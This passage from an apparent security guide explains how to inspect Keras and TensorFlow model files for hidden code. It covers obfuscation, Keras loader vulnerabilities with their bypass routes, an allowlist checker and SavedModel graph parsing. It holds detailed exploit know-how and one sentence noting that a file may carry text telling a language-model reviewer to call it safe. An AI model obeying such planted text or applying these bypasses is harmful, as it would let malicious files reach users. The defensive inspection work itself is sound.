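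These figures count a decompiler as successful if it printed any source, even if the source was wrong. Gorzynski and Donaldson's *FuzzFlesh* calls valid source that doesn't match the compiled code a "misdecompilation". The maintainer of xdis writes in PyPI's *Python cross-version byte-code library and disassembler* that every decompiler for standard Python he has encountered has numerous bugs, including those advertised as perfect.

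Measured accuracy is much lower than the success rates above. PyPI's *PyChD* gives results for another decompiler, PyChD, whose developer compared its output with the original source of 2,794 modules. With fixed rules alone, the structure of the recovered code exactly matched the original for 43.1% of modules. Adding one call to a large language model per module raised this to 86.5%. Some of the test code was probably in the language model's training data, so the developer also tested 200 newly generated modules, of which 21.0% matched with rules alone and 86.0% with the language model. Even with the language model, about one module in seven differed in structure from its original, though such a difference doesn't always change what the program does.

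Two kinds of error in PyChD's output matter especially to an inspector. When the rules can't reconstruct a function's body, PyChD writes `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing, with a comment that the body was not recovered. A reader who misses the comment could think the function is empty. The language model can also add code that isn't in the bytecode. For one module of Python's standard library, it wrote an import that the compiler had removed, so it must have memorized the line from the published source.

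Deliberately damaged bytecode is even harder to decompile. Chen and colleagues ran both decompilers on one file from each of their 1,009 crash groups, then compiled any recovered source and checked whether it caused the same kind of crash. None did. For 662 files the decompilers produced no usable source, for 285 the source didn't compile, and for 62 it compiled into a program that behaved differently. This is close to a worst case, because random changes can produce bytecode that no Python source would compile to. The decompiler crashed or had to be stopped in 23 runs, so decompilers, like `marshal`, need to run in a disposable process.

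Most Lambda functions have fewer than 20 instructions, so the disassembly is enough. Decompilation helps with longer functions, but the inspector should check its output against the instructions. PyLingual does this check automatically, and the PLDI 2025 tutorial *Perfect Decompilation of Python Bytecode with PyLingual* describes a web editor in which analysts can correct results that fail. With pycdc, the inspector can compile the recovered source under the matching version of Python, without running it, and compare its disassembly with the original. If the instructions, names and constants agree, the source accurately represents the function. Where they differ, the inspector should rely on the disassembly from the file.

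## What obfuscation hides from static inspection

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it is harder to read but still does the same thing. Companies use it to protect their code from copying, and attackers use it to conceal what a program will do. The program in Microsoft's proof of concept was plain text inside the function, but Microsoft noted that a more advanced attacker could obfuscate it. Some methods only slow an inspector down, but others leave part of the program out of the file, so an inspector can't recover that part by reading the file.

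Nobody appears to have counted these methods in model files, but researchers have in malicious packages on PyPI, Python's public package index. In *PyFEX*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,961 distinct malicious packages. About 77% ran code through functions such as `exec`, 56% encoded text, 36% used encryption, 6% used compression and 2% used a dedicated obfuscation tool. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports obfuscation in 40 of 92 malicious packages. All 40 used base64 or a similar encoding, which an inspector can reverse in seconds.

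### Encoded and encrypted text

In base64, the program `print('hello')` becomes `cHJpbnQoJ2hlbGxvJyk=`. If a function stores the program this way, its listing still shows the encoded text, the call that decodes it and the call that uses the result. Only the readable program is missing, and the inspector can recover it by decoding the text with a separate tool. The output may contain more encoded text, so the inspector should keep decoding until none is left, and save each stage. Compressed data needs the same kind of size limit as ZIP entries. Python's `pickletools` module can list the instructions in pickle data without loading it.

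Encrypted text also needs a key. If the key is in the function, its defaults or another part of the file, the inspector can decrypt the text as the program would. *CHASE* (2026) reports that about 40% of malicious packages use Fernet, a common Python encryption format. It describes a team of language-model agents that analyse packages and have a tool for decrypting Fernet.

If the program fetches its decryption key from a server, an inspector can't read the encrypted text from the file alone. Wang and colleagues call this rare. Their tool, which runs a program and forces it down both sides of every branch, can't decrypt such text either. The inspector can still see that the function fetches a key, decrypts something and runs the result, which is reason enough to reject the file.

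### Measuring randomness with entropy

Scanners often look for encoded or encrypted data by measuring its Shannon entropy, which describes how evenly a text uses its characters:

```
H = -sum of p × log2(p)
```

Here, p is the share of the text that one character makes up, and the sum covers every different character. The result is in bits per character. A text that repeats a single character scores 0, and the score rises as the text uses more characters more evenly. For the greeting program and its base64 form:

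```
print('hello')           14 characters: 10 occur once, 2 occur twice
H = 10 × (1/14) × log2(14) + 2 × (2/14) × log2(7)
  = 2.72 + 0.80
  = 3.52 bits per character

cHJpbnQoJ2hlbGxvJyk=     20 characters: 15 occur once, b twice, J three times
H = 15 × (1/20) × log2(20) + (2/20) × log2(10) + (3/20) × log2(20/3)
  = 3.24 + 0.33 + 0.41
  = 3.98 bits per character
```

The encoded text's entropy is only slightly higher because both strings are short. A 20-character string can't have entropy above log2(20), or 4.32. Entropy is more useful on strings of several hundred characters or more.

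The number of available symbols also limits entropy. Base64 uses 64 symbols, so its maximum is log2(64) = 6 bits per character, ignoring line breaks and trailing equals signs. A byte has 256 possible values, so arbitrary data can reach log2(256) = 8 bits per byte. Hexadecimal text uses only 16 symbols, so its maximum is log2(16) = 4 bits per character, slightly below ordinary English prose. A scanner that looks only for high entropy will therefore miss it, but a check for long strings containing only hexadecimal digits will find it.

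Harmless, unencrypted data can also have a high entropy score. Compression usually removes most of the unevenness in how often each byte value appears, so a compressed word list or small image scores close to 8, as encrypted data does. Entropy also ignores the order of the bytes, so a table of the numbers 0 to 255, one byte each, scores exactly 8.

Keras stores even harmless Lambda functions as base64, so the inspector should decode the function before scoring its long constants. A constant with a high score needs explaining, and the inspector can usually find the explanation in the instructions that use it.

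### Names built while the program runs

A function can call `sqrt` from Python's `math` module without containing that name, by joining "sq" and "rt" and looking up the result. A search for `sqrt` finds nothing, but the listing still shows the module, the two strings and the lookup, usually through `getattr`. The inspector can work out the name by following the string operations by hand or by repeating only those operations in a separate script. If one of the strings comes from outside the file, such as from an environment variable, the name may differ between machines and the inspector can't determine it.

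### Code split between layers or stored in the weights

All the Lambda functions in a model run in the same process, so one can leave a value in a shared module or a file for another to use. An inspector can see each function but may miss the connection, especially when reviewing the functions one at a time. Listing the files, modules and global names that each function reads or changes, in the order the model calls the layers, should reveal any that two functions share.

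Code stored among the weights looks like ordinary numbers. Measuring entropy does little to reveal it, because the last digits of trained weights already look random. The architecture must still contain something that reads the numbers, turns them into bytes or text and runs the result. A layer that only does mathematics doesn't need to make this conversion, so an inspector can look for it. Once the inspector knows which array holds the code, a separate script can apply the same conversion and save the output without running it.

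### A second stage fetched later

Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* describes a malicious Lambda layer in a Hugging Face model called `opendiffusion/sentimentcheck`. The layer's function contacted a web address, downloaded a program and ran it with a base64-encoded command. An inspector can see the address and the instruction to run the download, but not the downloaded program, because it is not in the model file.

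Downloading the program on a separate, isolated machine may recover it. However, the server can send different files to different visitors or replace the file later, so a harmless download proves little. The server may also be gone. When Wang and colleagues tested the control servers that their malicious packages contacted, only 29 still responded. The inspector can decide without the second program, because a layer that downloads and runs software is already doing far more than mathematics.

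### Behaviour that depends on the date, machine or input

Many malicious programs check their surroundings before acting. Of the packages Wang and colleagues studied, 16% checked the operating system and 22% looked for traces of particular software. They also describe PyLocky, a ransomware program written in Python, which sleeps for 9,999 seconds if the computer has less than 4 GB of memory. An automated test on a small virtual machine would probably end before PyLocky acted.

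Reading the code has an advantage here because the bytecode contains both branches. The inspector can see the test and what follows each outcome, but not which outcome will occur on the user's machine. The remedy is to read both branches and judge the function by the worse one. If the test compares a hash of the input with a stored value, the inspector may never learn which input triggers the harmful branch, but can still read that branch.

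Running a model shows only the branches that the test conditions trigger. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, note that some malicious models may respond only to particular inputs, and that the information supplied with a model is often too incomplete to tell a tester what inputs it expects. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, know of no model files in circulation that try to evade this kind of observation. They found 23 malicious files among 77,974 from Hugging Face, but in that survey they only loaded the models and made no predictions, so they would have missed code that runs only on certain inputs.

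### Bytecode that breaks the tools

An attacker can damage bytecode so that a disassembler or decompiler stops, crashes or prints something misleading. The inspector then loses a reliable listing, but can usually still search the raw bytes for readable names and text. Before suspecting an attack, the inspector should try another tool and rule out a damaged download and the wrong Python version.

A crash can involve memory corruption, which is more serious than a lost listing. Chen and colleagues found signs of memory corruption in 261 of their 1,009 crash groups.

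Keras saves functions that Python's compiler produced, so a normal save doesn't create malformed bytecode. If the bytecode is also malformed in a fresh copy of the file and no Python version can read it, the inspector should refuse the file.

### What no procedure can decide

Better tools can deal with many of these methods, but no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it will do harm. Fred Cohen, who wrote some of the earliest research on computer viruses, gave a short proof in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984). Suppose that a perfect detector D exists. Someone could then write this program:

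```
program P:
    if D(P) answers "harmless":  do harm
    otherwise:                   do nothing
```

Suppose a program P runs a detector D on itself, then does harm if D classifies it as harmless and does nothing if D classifies it as harmful. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Cohen's version concerned viruses, and the harm was infecting another program.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. It covers any property of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. Similar reasoning applies to a program's actions. For example, a program written to delete a file after a long calculation will delete it only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine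 this for every calculation.

These results rule out a method that is always right and always gives an answer, but a tool can still be useful if it is right about many programs and reports "unknown" for the rest. For example, a function that only divides its input by 2 is easy to recognize as harmless. The proofs also assume unlimited memory. Real computers have a fixed amount, but they still have far too many possible states for a tool to check them all.

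### Readable instructions with unpredictable results

*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007) showed that static analysis can fail in practice even when every instruction is available. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda took compiled programs for ordinary PC processors and replaced fixed numbers, such as the address of the next instruction to run, with what they called opaque constants. These are calculations that always produce the same number but are hard to predict without running them.

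In one version, a random value chooses between two paths 32 times in a row. All of the roughly four billion routes lead to the same number. A tool that follows every route runs out of time, and one that approximates can't determine the number.

A stronger version uses 3SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether any combination of true-or-false values meets every condition in a list. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to hold. This version uses lists that no combination can satisfy, so the calculation always gives 0. To be certain of this without running the program, a tool has to prove that the list has no solution. 3SAT is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

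Four commercial virus scanners could all recognise the three computer worms used to test the technique. After the changes, two of the scanners missed all three worms and the other two missed one each. A research tool designed to recognise behaviour despite superficial changes went from finding all three worms to finding none. With the simpler constants, the code of ordinary Linux programs grew by 237% on average. Programs that did heavy calculation took about 50% longer to run.

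Not all of this applies to Lambda functions. Much of the obfuscation's effect on the research tool came from confusing its disassembler, which is easier with PC programs because their instructions vary in length and can be mixed with data. Python's two-byte instructions and separately stored constants make that harder. Opaque calculations would still work in Python, but hundreds of logical conditions would stand out in a layer that should contain a line of mathematics. NP-completeness is also a worst-case property, and modern solvers can handle many individual problems quickly. Moser and colleagues add that most obfuscation stops working once the code runs, and they recommend observing the running code to complement static inspection.

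### Using language models to read obfuscated code

Language models can explain unfamiliar code quickly but may rely too much on names. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`. The model calculated the answer using the familiar formula associated with that name instead of following the code. The names in a Lambda function come from whoever made the file, so they could suggest the wrong formula.

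Obfuscation can also lead a language model to flag harmless code. In tests described in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), GPT-4.1 examined obfuscated Python packages and missed 13 malicious ones, but raised 637 false alarms. The published rates imply that it flagged about 62% of the harmless packages. When given information about suspicious sequences of actions, it raised 25 false alarms and missed 10 malicious packages. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a language model summarises what the code does before classifying it. Accuracy was 96.5% on obfuscated packages, 2.5 percentage points lower than on the originals. The obfuscation tool in that test replaced names with random strings, raising the names' entropy from 2.8 to 4.9, but left the harmful calls unchanged.

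Restoring readable code is harder than classifying it. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder on code recovered from compiled programs after an obfuscator had added false branches. The model raised the score for similarity to the original wording from 33% to 49%, but raised the score for preserving the meaning only from 71% to 73%. A cleaner-looking version may therefore be little more accurate. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) reports that step-by-step guidance helped language models with C programs, but all of them sometimes produced false details, and they did worse as the layers of obfuscation increased.

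GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current error rates may be lower. An inspector should still check a language model's explanation against the disassembly. Ordinary software should do the decoding, because language models can miscopy long random strings. *CHASE* keeps such strings inside its tools for this reason. The function may also contain text aimed at the language model, such as a request to call the file safe.

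### Refusing what cannot be read

A reviewer can refuse any model with a function that remains partly unreadable after decoding, and ask its author for the source code or a version without the function. This policy is safe even though the general problem of deciding whether a program is malicious is undecidable, because the reviewer refuses the unclear cases. It suits Keras models because most don't need a Lambda layer, and a typical Lambda function is short enough to read in full.

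For Python software in general, Wang and colleagues argue that flagging all obfuscated code would cause too many false alarms, because legitimate developers use tools such as PyArmor to protect their work. In tests reported in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, obfuscation raised one rule-based scanner's false-positive rate from 11% to 55%.

Flagging unreadable code would probably affect a much smaller share of models, although nobody seems to have measured this directly. Protect AI scanned more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face and found 3,354, or less than 1%, that used functions capable of running arbitrary code. Only some of those would contain unreadable code. However, the count covers every format, and the share of Keras models with Lambda layers could be much higher.

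Stricter policies can reject more harmless models. Refusing every Lambda layer would also reject readable ones, such as HiddenLayer's padding function. Digregorio and colleagues found in their 2025 tests that JFrog's scanner labelled models with harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe" and described the layers as containing malicious code. An incomplete allowlist can also reject harmless models. Ali and Case report that PickleBall, a tool that permits only the functions a model's library is known to need, refused 51 of 252 harmless models, or 20%. Those models used pickle, so the figure is only a rough guide for Keras.

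The harmless models most likely to be treated as suspicious are old ones, whose bytecode needs a Python version the inspector doesn't have, and commercial ones whose authors want to keep a method secret. Trying more Python versions solves the first problem. For the second, the author could show the reviewer the source code privately, or replace the layer with a custom class and supply its code separately. The reviewer then has to read that code and confirm that users will run the same version.

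## Configuration entries that run code without embedded bytecode

A model file with no embedded bytecode can still run code, because Keras looks up classes and functions by name on the machine that loads the file. The sender chooses the names and arguments, and the user's Python installation supplies the code. A search for Lambda bytecode finds nothing in such a file, so the inspector also has to check every name in the architecture and the arguments that go with it.

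### How Keras turns an entry into an object

Keras 3 describes each object in the architecture with four main fields:

```
{
  "module": "keras.layers",
  "class_name": "Dense",
  "registered_name": null,
  "config": {"name": "dense", "units": 64, "activation": "relu"}
}
```

Keras uses the first two fields to find the class, and `config` holds the class's settings. It uses `registered_name` only for custom classes. A reference to a function has the same fields, but `class_name` is `function` and `config` is the function's name.

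In the Keras source code from before version 3.9, the loader handles an entry in this order:

1. If `class_name` is a special marker such as `__tensor__` or `__lambda__`, Keras deals with the entry directly.
2. Keras looks for a matching class or function that the user's program has registered or supplied. A match here takes priority over everything below.
3. If `module` is `keras` or begins with `keras.`, Keras looks for the name in its own public interface.
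4. If it still has no match, Keras imports the module and takes the named object from it.
5. If the result is a function, Keras returns it as it is. If it is a class, Keras calls the class's `from_config` method, which normally creates the object with the contents of `config` as its arguments.

Safe mode is designed to block embedded bytecode (CVE-2024-3660), and in this code it rejects entries only at step 1. According to the Keras documentation, safe mode guards against code saved in the model file but does not isolate the loader from the local Python environment. That environment includes functions already on the user's machine.

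The same documentation says that Keras ignores `config` when a registered class matches, but the source code still passes `config` to that class. The inspector should therefore check the settings of custom layers too.

Importing a Python module runs its top-level code, so an inspection tool should compare names as text and never import a module to find out what a name refers to.

### Functions from any module

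Before Keras 3.9, step 4 accepted any module that Python could import, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-1550. *GHSA-48G7-3X6R-XFHP* (2025), an advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE, describes a hand-edited `config.json` that names functions and their arguments. According to the advisory, Keras calls these functions during loading, even in safe mode.

Digregorio and colleagues made Keras treat a function that starts programs as a layer. Keras looked up the layer's class name, found the function, and returned it without further checks, as in step 5. Functional models call their layers during loading, so the function ran, with arguments from `inbound_nodes`, the part of a layer's entry that records its inputs.

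JFrog reached the same result with a Lambda layer whose `function` setting referred to an existing function. A Lambda layer always calls its function with the layer's input as the first argument and the contents of `arguments` as keyword arguments. Many functions would fail when called that way, but JFrog found one in Python's standard library that worked and would call a second function named among its arguments.

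JFrog's *Keras model with Custom Layers calling malicious functions* describes finding such references by looking for entries whose `class_name` is `function` and comparing the module and function with well-known dangerous names, such as `system` and `eval`. This works for references in Lambda layers, but it misses a function used in place of a layer, because `class_name` then holds the function's own name. An inspector should check the `module` and `class_name` of every entry, and look for further references inside `arguments` and `inbound_nodes`.

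Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, imports modules only from `keras`, `keras_hub`, `keras_cv` and `keras_nlp`. For users who can't upgrade, GCVE recommends loading only models from trusted sources and archives created with Keras. The second condition is hard to verify, since anyone can edit the JSON in a ZIP archive without changing the rest.

### Keras's own utilities

Eight days after the release, JFrog pointed out that Keras contains functions an attacker can use. One is `keras.utils.get_file`, which a Lambda layer could call to download a file from an address the sender chose into a folder the sender chose. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2025-8747), warns that an attacker could overwrite the list of SSH keys that grant remote access to the user's account. The model file contains no Python code for safe mode to block.

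The version 3.9 fix checked which package a function came from, but not what kind of object it was. The check may not have applied to `get_file` at all, because it is part of the import at step 4. In the earlier source code, Keras looks up its public names at step 3 and returns any match before reaching that import.

CVE-2025-9906 is a more serious vulnerability based on the same gap. Digregorio and colleagues used one Keras function to turn off safe mode and another to load a model without that protection, which let them run arbitrary code. They note that other combinations of internal functions could do the same.

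Keras 3.11.0 fixed both flaws. According to Digregorio and colleagues, an object from an imported module must now be a `KerasSaveable`, the type that Keras's layers, models and similar objects share, and a denylist blocks several utility functions. GitLab adds that Keras now applies safe mode before it reads any configuration from the file, so the configuration can't switch safe mode off. JFrog had also suggested options to refuse all Lambda layers and to let users list the functions a Lambda layer may call.

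An inspector can find both attacks in the `function` and `arguments` settings of Lambda layers. References to functions in `keras.utils`, `keras.config`, `keras.models` or `keras.saving` need review even though the module names look official.

### A PyTorch model inside a layer's settings

The next flaw, CVE-2025-49655, involved `TorchModuleWrapper`, which Keras correctly identified as one of its own classes. The class lets a Keras model use a PyTorch model as a layer. Its settings store the PyTorch model as base64 text in a field called `module`. This is different from the `module` field one level up, which locates the class.

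HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) shows that `from_config` decoded this text and passed it to PyTorch's `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-49655* explains that PyTorch then falls back on pickle. An attacker's code can therefore run before Keras has finished creating the layer, even if the model never uses that layer.

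The flaw affects Keras versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, so it first appeared in the release that fixed the previous two. NVD's *CVE-2025-49655 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says both local and remote model files can trigger it. PyTorch has to be installed because the method imports it, but Keras doesn't have to use it for computation. HiddenLayer loaded its remote example with Keras running on the JAX library instead.

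HiddenLayer reported the problem on 30 July 2025, Keras released a fix on 13 August, and HiddenLayer disclosed the details on 17 October. According to *CVE-2025-49655*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, the fix changed `from_config`, which had loaded the data without any check, even in safe mode.

The inspector should look for `TorchModuleWrapper` and save its inner `module` text, which will also appear in the list of long strings that the recursive walk keeps. The text is encoded in base64. PyTorch normally saves a model as a ZIP archive, so the pickle data is usually in a file inside the decoded archive. The inspector can list the pickle instructions with `pickletools`. Legitimate wrapped models also contain pickle data, so the inspector has to read the instructions to tell a malicious model from a legitimate one.

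### Settings that name a file or another model

An attacker can exploit CVE-2025-12058 without a function reference or encoded data. The `StringLookup` layer turns words into numbers using a word list, which a programmer can supply directly or as a file location. NVD's *CVE-2025-12058 Detail* says that the layer's `vocabulary` setting accepts local and remote paths, and that Keras accessed them when loading a `.keras` archive, even in safe mode.

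If the path is local, the layer reads a file the sender chose from the user's machine, and the file's contents could leave the machine if the user later shares the model. If the path is remote, the user's machine contacts an address the sender chose, possibly one on a company's internal network that the sender can't reach directly. Security advisories call this server-side request forgery. The flaw doesn't run the attacker's code. GCVE's *GHSA-mq84-hjqx-cwf2* (2025) rates it as moderate and lists 3.12.0 as the fixed version.

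The inspector should check that `vocabulary` is a list or null. The layer is designed to accept a file path, so a path there isn't proof of an attack, but the inspector needs to identify the file it refers to. `TextVectorization` has a setting with the same name and purpose, so the check should cover every layer.

CVE-2026-1462 involves the `filepath` setting of a `TFSMLayer`, which points to a whole SavedModel. NVD's *CVE-2026-1462 Detail* (2026) says the attacker's code runs during inference, so loading the file may show nothing unusual.

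NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2* lists the same safe-mode block on this layer as the release notes for version 3.12.1, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2547* (2026) marks 3.12.1 to 3.12.3 as affected. The release notes are probably more reliable, because the OSV entry marks every version before 3.13.2 as vulnerable, including some from years before the `.keras` format existed. A tool that checks installed versions against the OSV entry may raise a false alarm for these 3.12 versions.

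### Versions and fields

| Flaw | What to check | Affected Keras versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | `module` and `class_name` of every entry; `arguments` and `inbound_nodes` | Before 3.9 | 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | `function` and `arguments` in Lambda layers | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9906 | The same | Before 3.11.0 | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-49655 | Inner `module` text in `TorchModuleWrapper` | 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 | 3.11.3 |
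| CVE-2025-12058 | `vocabulary` | Before 3.12.0 | 3.12.0 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | `filepath` in `TFSMLayer` | Before 3.13.2, except probably 3.12.1 to 3.12.3 | 3.13.2, and 3.12.1 according to its release notes |

For HDF5 files, Keras ignored safe mode until 3.11.3, a separate flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-9905.

Some of these protections apply only while safe mode is on. `load_model` turns it on by default, but other functions that rebuild layers may not. OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* lists `keras.layers.deserialize` and `keras.models.clone_model` among the functions that could still restore Lambda bytecode in version 3.14.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the same gap for `TorchModuleWrapper.from_config` in 3.15.0. Developers of services that accept layer configurations as JSON should take particular care, because these services may never call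 `load_model`.

### An allowlist check

Keras first restricted the packages it would import from, then the kinds of object it would accept, then what individual layers could do with their settings. Each new attack used something that the previous fix still permitted. A denylist of dangerous names has the same weakness. In March 2025, a list of well-known dangerous functions would probably not have included `get_file`, and no list of functions would have caught a path in `vocabulary`. In their 2026 paper, Digregorio and colleagues use CVE-2025-1550 to argue that rule-based scanning depends on already knowing the technique.

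An allowlist reverses the question, so that the inspector needs to know only what an ordinary model contains. The check has four rules:

- Every class must be on a list of expected classes, with its exact module. A rule that accepts anything beginning with `keras` would repeat the gap in version 3.9.
- Every function must be on a separate, shorter list, mainly of activation and loss functions.
- Settings must not contain file paths, web addresses or long unexplained text.
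- If the architecture refers to another model, the inspector must examine that model too.

The list of allowed classes should exclude `Lambda`, `TorchModuleWrapper` and `TFSMLayer`, even though they belong to Keras, because their settings can bring in outside code. It should also exclude the marker `__typespec__`, which in the older source code makes Keras look up the class named in a different field, `spec_name`.

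The function below applies the first three rules to parsed JSON:

```python
CLASSES = {("keras", "Sequential"), ("keras.layers", "Dense")}
FUNCTIONS = {("keras.activations", "relu")}
NO_TEXT = {"vocabulary", "filepath"}        # text here would name a file

def check(value, path="", key=""):
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        if "class_name" in value:
            is_function = value["class_name"] == "function"
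            name = value.get("config" if is_function else "class_name")
            target = (str(value.get("module")), str(name))
            custom = not is_function and value.get("registered_name")
            if custom or target not in (FUNCTIONS if is_function else CLASSES):
                print(["not on list", path, *target])
        for k, child in value.items():
            check(child, f"{path}.{k}", k)
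    elif isinstance(value, list):
        for i, child in enumerate(value):
            check(child, f"{path}[{i}]")
    elif isinstance(value, str):
        if key in NO_TEXT or len(value) > 60 or "/" in value or "\\" in value:
            print(["text", path, value[:60]])
```

These lists cover only the example that follows. Lists for real models also need entries for initialisers, number-type policies, optimisers and harmless markers such as `__keras_tensor__`. An organisation can start by collecting the module and class names from models it has built itself, then review each addition.

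The test for slashes misses a bare file name such as `words.txt` when it is the value of an unfamiliar setting. It also flags harmless text, such as "and/or" in a word list. A stricter version would record the expected type of each setting for each class, so that `units` must be a whole number and `vocabulary` must be a list.

For older HDF5 and JSON files, the tool can compare only class names. It should also report any Lambda layer whose `function_type` is `function`, even though the reference is only a short string.

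### A worked example

The model below has an ordinary layer, a custom layer and a Lambda layer with a harmless reference to the square-root function in Python's `math` module. The example leaves out settings that don't affect the check.

```
{"module": "keras", "class_name": "Sequential", "registered_name": null,
 "config": {"name": "demo", "layers": [

  {"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Dense", "registered_name": null,
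   "config": {"name": "dense", "units": 64, "activation": "relu"}},

  {"module": "my_project.layers", "class_name": "Scale",
   "registered_name": "my_package>Scale",
   "config": {"name": "scale", "factor": 2}},

  {"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Lambda", "registered_name": null,
   "config": {"name": "root", "function": {
     "module": "math", "class_name": "function",
     "config": "sqrt", "registered_name": "sqrt"}}}
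]}}
```

The check prints three findings:

```
['not on list', '.config.layers[1]', 'my_project.layers', 'Scale']
['not on list', '.config.layers[2]', 'keras.layers', 'Lambda']
['not on list', '.config.layers[2].config.function', 'math', 'sqrt']
```

The `Dense` layer passes. Its class is on the list, and its settings are a number and two short words.

The `Scale` layer is probably legitimate, but its code isn't in the file. The inspector needs to find the class that the user's program registers as `my_package>Scale` and read what it does with `factor`.

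The last two findings are related. Computing a square root can't harm the machine, but an ordinary Keras model has no reason to refer to Python's `math` module, because Keras has its own square-root function that works on arrays. The inspector should ask the author why the reference is there. Keras 3.9 and later would refuse it because `math` isn't one of the four permitted packages, while earlier versions would import the module and use the function.

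### Custom layers and false alarms

The check's main drawback is that it flags every custom layer, including legitimate ones. Digregorio and colleagues warn that allowlists need continuous maintenance and can make software harder to use. New Keras versions add layers and sometimes move existing ones, so a check with an out-of-date list will also reject ordinary models. Reviewers who see too many of these findings may start approving them without reading them.

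An organisation can reduce the work by approving each custom layer once. A reviewer reads the layer's code, including the methods that run during loading, and adds its module, class, registered name and source file hash to the project's list of approved layers. If the code changes, the approval lapses. Reviewers still need to check the settings in every new model file, because the sender chooses them. For example, a layer that opens a file named in its settings could be safe in one model and harmful in another.

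Custom layers carry less risk in Keras 3.9 and later, which no longer import custom classes from other packages automatically. The user's program has to register or supply them, or loading fails. A sender can get around this by asking users to install a package that provides the missing layer. The inspector should then review the package too, since importing it runs its author's code.

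## Checking the operations in a SavedModel graph

A SavedModel can read files and contact servers without any embedded Python, because TensorFlow has built-in operations for both. These operations are stored in `saved_model.pb`, so a search of the Keras layer descriptions won't find them. The inspector has to list every operation in the file, pick out the ones that do more than calculate, and find which files or network addresses they use.

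### How the file describes a computation

According to TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*, `saved_model.pb` holds the model's program and a set of named signatures. Each signature is an entry point that identifies a function with arrays as its inputs and outputs. The file may also hold several variants of the model. This is rare, but each variant has its own graph, so the inspector should go through all of them. The parts that matter most have this structure:

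```
SavedModel
  meta_graphs              one entry for each variant of the model
    graph_def
      node                 the operations in the main graph
      library.function     functions, each with its own list of nodes
    collection_def         named lists, some of them steps to run on loading
    signature_def          entry points
    asset_file_def         extra files, such as word lists
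```

Each node is one operation. It has a `name`, an operation type in `op`, a list of the nodes that supply its `input`, and fixed settings called attributes in `attr`. Constants are also nodes, with the type `Const` and the value in an attribute, so a file path is often in a different node from the operation that opens the file. The inspector should go by a node's type rather than its name, because whoever made the file chose the names and could have called a `WriteFile` node `normalise`.

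TensorFlow 2 usually puts most of a model's operations in the function library. The main graph calls these functions through nodes such as `StatefulPartitionedCall`, which have an attribute that specifies the function to call. Functions can call other functions, and `If` and `While` nodes refer to functions for their branches and loop bodies.

The search must also cover operations that don't contribute to the prediction. Within a function, TensorFlow normally runs operations with side effects, such as writing a file, even if nothing uses their results. One sample model in JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* writes a file and returns its input plus 2, so the output doesn't reveal the write.

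Some operations run as soon as TensorFlow loads the model. The Hugging Face user shiyamganesh reports in *tensorflow savedmodel mainop save scanner bypass poc* that this applies to operations under `saved_model_main_op`, an entry in `collection_def`. Older models may use an entry called `legacy_init_op`, and newer ones a signature called `__saved_model_init_op`. Ordinary models need these operations, for example to fill lookup tables. The Python loader can also run initialisation functions that the file's object list attaches to such tables, so it is safest to assume that any operation in the file could run during loading.

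### Listing every operation

A cut-down schema is enough to read the graph, as it was for the Keras records. The inspector saves this one as `graph_ops.proto` and compiles it with `protoc`:

```
syntax = "proto3";
package inspect_ops;

message Tensor     { int32 dtype = 1; bytes tensor_content = 4;
                     repeated bytes string_val = 8; }
message Func       { string name = 1; }
message ListAttr   { repeated bytes s = 2; repeated Tensor tensor = 8;
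                     repeated Func func = 9; }
message Attr       { ListAttr list = 1; bytes s = 2; Tensor tensor = 8;
                     Func func = 10; }
message Node       { string name = 1; string op = 2;
                     repeated string input = 3; map<string, Attr> attr = 5; }
message Arg        { string name = 1; }
message OpDef      { string name = 1; repeated Arg input_arg = 2; }
message Function   { OpDef signature = 1; repeated Node node_def = 3;
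                     map<string, string> ret = 4; }
message Library    { repeated Function function = 1; }
message Graph      { repeated Node node = 1; Library library = 2; }
message Names      { repeated string value = 1; }
message Collection { Names node_list = 1; }
message TensorInfo { string name = 1; }
message Signature  { map<string, TensorInfo> outputs = 2; }
message Asset      { TensorInfo tensor_info = 1; string filename = 2; }
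message MetaGraph  { Graph graph_def = 2;
                     map<string, Collection> collection_def = 4;
                     map<string, Signature> signature_def = 5;
                     repeated Asset asset_file_def = 6; }
message SavedModel { repeated MetaGraph meta_graphs = 2; }
```

The script below prints every node in the main graph and in every library function, along with any text in its attributes. It then prints the extra files and the steps that run when the model loads.

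```python
# graph_check.py
from pathlib import Path
from graph_ops_pb2 import SavedModel

def strings(node):
    found = []
    for a in node.attr.values():
        found += [a.s, *a.list.s]
        for t in [a.tensor, *a.list.tensor]:
            found += t.string_val
            if t.dtype == 7:                     # text packed into one field
                found.append(t.tensor_content)
    return [s for s in found if s]

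def places(graph):
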